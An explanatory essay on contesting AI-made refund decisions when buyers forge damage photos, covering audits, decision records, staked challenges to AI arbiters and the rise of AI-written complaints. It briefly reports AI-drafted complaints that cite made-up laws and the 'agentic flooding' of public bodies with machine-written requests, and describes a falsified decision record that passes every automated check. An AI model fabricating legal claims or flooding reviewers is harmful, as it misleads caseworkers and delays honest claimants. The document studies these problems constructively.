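Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*, an August 2026 article for merchants, recommends checking the account's refund history and running reverse-image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture. The searches don't burden honest buyers unless they produce a false match, for example when someone uses the same photo in separate claims for two cups from one broken parcel. They catch only cheats who reuse a picture, and no study seems to have measured how many do.

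Zhang and colleagues suggest a fraud database that several platforms would share without exposing customers' data. It would catch fraudulent buyers who move from one marketplace to another. But a mistaken entry would also affect an honest buyer on all of those platforms, so buyers would need a way to see and correct their entries.

They also propose fixing a verifiable marker to the goods. If the seller put a unique code on the base of each cup and recorded it before posting, she could tell whether a returned cup was the one she sent. That would have settled the ombudsman's case in which nobody could be sure whether Mr B got the same item back. The code is weaker evidence of damage, because a dishonest buyer can photograph the real cup and its code, then use software to add a crack. The marketplace could ask the buyer for a live video in which he turns the cup over on request, showing the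 code and the crack together, though merchants told Zhang and colleagues that buyers often refuse to send extra video. The seller also has to pay for the codes, which don't suit goods such as cherries.

Getting the goods back is the best test of a damage claim because it shows whether the item is broken. But returns can also be fraudulent. Practical Ecommerce cites an industry estimate that 9 percent of the $849.9 billion in goods returned to US retailers in 2025 involved fraud. It also warns against spending $100,000 on a policy that prevents $30,000 of fraud. Requiring every buyer to return the goods is hardest on people who live far from a post office or whose fruit has rotted.

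### The ceiling on appeals

However good a test is, it does nothing for cases in which nobody uses it. Suppose 100 wrongful refunds get through, and sellers appeal 30 of them. If reviewers look at the same photo again and reverse 10 percent of the appealed refunds, they correct 3. If they make an independent check, such as inspecting the returned cup, and reverse 70 percent, they correct 21. In general,

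corrected refunds = wrongful refunds × share appealed × share of those reversed.

If people appeal 30 of 100 wrong decisions, even a perfect reviewer can correct only those 30. The share appealed is probably low for small sums. A fruit seller who loses 20 yuan, for example, is often better off not appealing.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, makes a related argument about content moderation. It shows that successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, no matter who chooses to appeal. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, at least 4.7 percent were wrong, so the platform has missed a target of 3 percent. It would have missed that target even if a third of the reversals were goodwill gestures or mistakes. But a low number of reversals does not show that the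 other decisions were right, and finding that out requires reviewing a sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

Their method counts a reversal only if the second reviewer saw the same material as the first, which limits its use for forged evidence. If the seller wins because the cup came back whole, they would treat that as a new decision on new evidence and leave it out. A marketplace using this measure could therefore pay many forged claims and still appear to meet its target.

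The usual answer is a random audit, in which the platform picks decided cases by lot and checks them whether or not anyone complained. Suppose a marketplace has granted 10,000 refunds, 100 of them wrongly, and audits 1,000 with a check that catches 70 percent of the wrongful ones. It will find about 7 and can infer that there are about 100 in all. By chance, it could easily find anywhere from 3 to 12, which would put the estimate between 43 and 171. This estimate is rough, but much better than a count of appeals. The audit corrects only a few refunds, and its main uses are to measure the problem and to make cheats less confident that a small claim will go unexamined.

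An audit has to bring in new evidence to do this. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board picked 5 to 10 percent of its draft opinions at random for quality review, but the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often the higher court sent cases back.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a way to audit as few AI decisions as possible while keeping uncorrected errors below a set limit. The method can use the AI's stated confidence to choose which decisions to check, and it assumes that the auditor always finds an error if there is one. Both the stated confidence and this assumption are unreliable for forged photos, because a good forgery makes the AI confident, and an auditor who has only the photo will often miss it too.

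*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of SNAP, the US food-aid programme, to compare reviewing only the cases that AI flags with also reviewing some of the rest. Assuming that the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors when only flagged cases were reviewed, and 25 did when some unflagged cases were reviewed too. Assuming that it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Reviewing unflagged cases helped more when the AI was worse, but it helped even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, because some errors leave no trace that it can find.

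### What a record of the decision should contain

To contest a decision, a seller has to know the basis for it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out ten questions a record must answer so that a later reader can explain a decision, determine its scope, reconstruct it and challenge it. Brandes arrived at the questions by leaving out one answer at a time and asking whether the reader could still do all four.

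The table applies the questions to the cup refund. The last two columns report what Brandes found when he applied the same questions to the EU's public database of statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act. He checked which answers the database's format can hold and how many of 25 real statements gave a full answer.

| Question | Answer for the cup | Does the database format hold it? | Full answers, of 25 |
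|---|---|---|---|
| Who claimed what? | The buyer says the cup arrived broken | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The seller says she posted it whole | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision use? | The buyer's photo and the tracking data | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The marketplace's refund software | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Refund if the photo shows damage | Yes | 7 |
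| What was the result, and how long does it hold? | £20 to the buyer, permanently | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That the seller posted a broken cup | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The photo is genuine | No | 1 |
| Can someone work through it again? | Yes, with the same photo and software | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | To the marketplace, with new evidence, in 30 days | No | 0 |

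The format therefore answers four questions fully, two partly and four not at all. This is less serious than it sounds, because the Act requires platforms to include the route of appeal in the notice they send the user, and only the public copy omits it. The actual statements are more disappointing than the format. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform typed "VIDE", French for "empty", in the box for the facts. Another admitted that it copied in a date so that the form would upload.

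The sample is small, and all but two of the statements date from one day. A language model graded them, and Brandes then checked the grades. He applied a fairly generous standard, and under a stricter one the three 7s in the table become 1s. He also designed the record format he recommends, so somebody else should repeat the exercise.

Software can check only some of this automatically. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records. The basic format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, including those with blank answers. Three stricter checks caught the rest, as he had designed them to do. He then wrote a false version of a record in which an annotator and a model had disagreed with the result. The false version said that everyone had agreed, and it passed every check. Only a comparison with the annotators' own log would have exposed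 it.

A marketplace reviewer could likewise write that he had phoned the courier when he hadn't, and nothing in the file would show that the claim was false, though the courier's own records might.

A record based on a forged photo is different because it can be accurate, like a file that records a passenger's false complaint. Brandes accepts that a good record may describe a wrong decision, and values it for helping someone find the mistake. The cup seller would benefit most from a line stating that the refund depends on the photo being genuine, because she would then know what to disprove.

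### Changes to the appeal

Several procedural changes would make use of the record, starting with telling people which evidence is missing while they can still supply it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a law paper about government agencies, suggests that an AI assistant could explain a decision, list the deadlines and say what further evidence would strengthen the case, though it acknowledges that the line between such information and legal advice is blurry. A marketplace could tell the cup seller that a courier's damage report would count and that another photo of the unbroken cup would not. It would be safer for the marketplace to request the report directly from the courier, because a list of winning documents also helps forgers.

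The seller should also see the buyer's photo, and the buyer should see the seller's answer. Buyers' photos often show the inside of their homes, so the marketplace may have to crop them, but the seller should still be able to see whether the handle is the right shape.

The reviewer then needs sources outside the case file. Du and colleagues found that successful appeals at Amazon involved more checks than unsuccessful ones. A marketplace could give reviewers a small budget per case for a phone call, a prepaid return label or a query to the courier, and require them to spend it when the two sides contradict each other about a physical fact.

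If the seller wins, the marketplace should return the £20 and any selling fee she lost. It should also remove any resulting defect on her record or bad review, and restore her place in the search results. If the buyer has already spent the money, the marketplace may have to pay the seller itself. That seems fair when the marketplace chose to pay the buyer first, although it would probably recover the cost through fees.

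Finally, one proven forgery should reopen the same buyer's other claims. This raises the ceiling on appeals. Take the earlier example, in which each wrongful refund has a 21 percent chance of correction (30 percent appealed, 70 percent of those reversed), and suppose that the 100 refunds went to 20 buyers who each cheated five times. The chance that at least one of a buyer's five refunds comes to light is

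1 − 0.79⁵ = 69 percent.

If the marketplace then finds the other four as well, it corrects about 69 refunds instead of 21, with no extra appeals. With rereading alone, the number corrected rises only from 3 to 14. The real gain would be smaller, because cheats open new accounts and the marketplace must still check each old claim, since a buyer who forged one photo may have told the truth about another parcel.

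### Staked challenges and AI arbiters

Some proposals let AI make the ruling and rely on people with money at risk to catch its mistakes. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which traders submit evidence as well as bets. A language model accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons. For a limited time, anyone willing to stake money can bid in an auction for the right to dispute the ruling. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the model decides again using the full history. If it reverses its ruling, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the platform keeps the stake.

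The authors reason that only people who know the model is wrong will find a challenge worth making. They developed the idea for questions such as which AI model is best at a task, and have not tried it on refunds. In a refund dispute, let *V* be the price at stake, *S* the deposit, *B* the reward and *p* the chance of winning. A challenge pays on average when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *V* + *B*).

With a £20 cup, a £10 deposit and a £2 reward, the seller needs a 31 percent chance of winning to break even, far less than the 88 percent she needed in card arbitration, where the fee was $600 for an $80 order. But *p* is her chance of persuading the model, not the chance that she is right. She may have no way to show that she posted the cup intact, even though she knows she did. The design lets the challenger add an argument but does not oblige the judge to look for facts. A confident cheat could also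 stake money, and an auction for the right to challenge would favour whoever has more money.

Prediction markets already use something similar, with people as judges. On Polymarket, where users bet on real events, anyone can propose the outcome by posting a bond. If somebody disputes it, holders of a digital token called UMA may vote on the answer. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five language models 259 disputed markets and told them to search the web only for information from before the vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, gave the same answer as the token holders in 232 cases (90 percent), and the weakest did so in 185 (71 percent). The paper compares these results with chance, but not with a simple rule such as always answering "No", which could do well if that is how most disputes end.

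As with Amazon's software, agreement with the people who decided doesn't show that the answers were right. One disputed market, which drew more than $200 million, asked whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, but voters chose "No", and many traders called the result unfair. The models could also rely on news reports of what the president wore, while whoever judges a refund has no such reports about a cup in a parcel. The result is decent evidence that a model can apply a written rule to public facts much as a group of voters would, but it gives little reason to expect the model to notice a forged photo.

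The models were poor at predicting which markets would end in dispute. Given only each market's rules, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from unclear or changing facts rather than unclear wording. If refund disputes are similar, a marketplace can't avoid them just by writing better terms.

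### The case for a right to contest

Legal scholars have argued for a right to challenge automated decisions since before AI could generate fake photos. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron examined government computer systems that cut off people's benefits. Programmers had sometimes changed the law while translating it into code, and the people affected got notices that didn't explain the decisions. She proposed that such systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer, because people tend to trust its answers too readily.

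In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban proposed that the United States adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide rules. They compare designs on two scales, one running from precise rules to broad standards and the other from purely procedural rights to rights that also give people substantive grounds for winning. Card chargebacks, with their fixed deadlines and listed grounds, are close to the precise end of the first scale. Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives a right to contest but does not say how, is close to the broad end.

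Marco Almada, in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), argued that designers should design systems from the start so that people can challenge their decisions. A reviewer added at the end may lack the information or the power to change anything. The forty-minute durian appeal supports his argument, since the platform had built no way to ask anyone but the buyer about the fruit.

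These arguments work best when one powerful body decides about one person. A refund dispute is between two ordinary people, and making it easier for the seller to reopen the case makes the buyer less certain of the refund. An honest buyer whose cup did arrive broken might reasonably prefer a quick decision that is occasionally wrong. This is a reason to give both sides the same rights, and to hold the money through the appeal period only when the evidence conflicts.

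### Cost, delay, privacy and AI-written appeals

Cost is the most obvious objection. Large US merchants in a survey sponsored by Mastercard spent about $128 on each chargeback. A marketplace that investigated every £20 claim would spend more than it refunds. It couldn't investigate everything, but it could still run a cheap check on flagged cases or audit one case in fifty at random.

Delay hurts whoever is waiting for the money. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and few buyers would wait that long for £20. Checking evidence with a courier or supplier adds more time, depending on how fast they answer. Small claims therefore need a short deadline and a rule for what happens when nobody replies.

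Protecting privacy can make evidence easier to fake, as it did with content credentials. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the designers made checks for revoked certificates optional and allowed location data to sit outside the signed part of a file to protect users' privacy. Those choices let an attacker use a compromised key or insert a false location. The researchers suggest ways to protect privacy without these gaps, such as a published list of revoked certificates that software can consult without revealing which photo it is checking.

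The newest objection is that AI makes it so easy to write an appeal that reviewers will drown in them. Complaint bodies have some evidence of this:

- At the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, up to a third of a sample of complaints appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted, and some took caseworkers a long time to verify, according to Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*.
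- Australia's financial complaints body received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent in a year, as Capital Brief reported. The body said that AI-written complaints can include irrelevant facts or legal arguments that don't apply.
- The UK's Property Ombudsman has seen complaints rise by more than 50 percent, and finds the relevant evidence harder to pick out of machine-drafted submissions, according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*.
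- Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian report, quotes a Labour Party caseworker who thinks half of the emails the party receives involve AI. Researchers have named the practice of swamping public bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding".

These figures don't show how much of the growth comes from AI, or how many of the extra complaints lack merit. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 54 percent more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and believes part of the rise came from chatbots telling people the office exists. Some of those people presumably had good complaints they would not otherwise have made.

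One aim of these proposals is to make small disputes cheaper to appeal. If an AI tool cut the cost of appealing over the 20-yuan box of cherries from 12.50 yuan to 1 yuan, the seller would need only a 5 percent chance of winning, instead of 63 percent, for an appeal to be worthwhile. More sellers with good cases would appeal, so more wrong decisions could be corrected. But more sellers with hopeless cases would appeal too, and the platform would still have to pay a person to read every appeal.

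A well-written appeal doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a photo is real. The Property Ombudsman decided not to require people to declare AI use, and uses AI itself to manage its workload. A marketplace could further reduce the reading by replacing the free-text appeal with a short form that asks for the courier's reference number, the code on the cup and permission to contact the supplier. A reviewer could check those answers in a minute, whether a person or an AI filled in the form.
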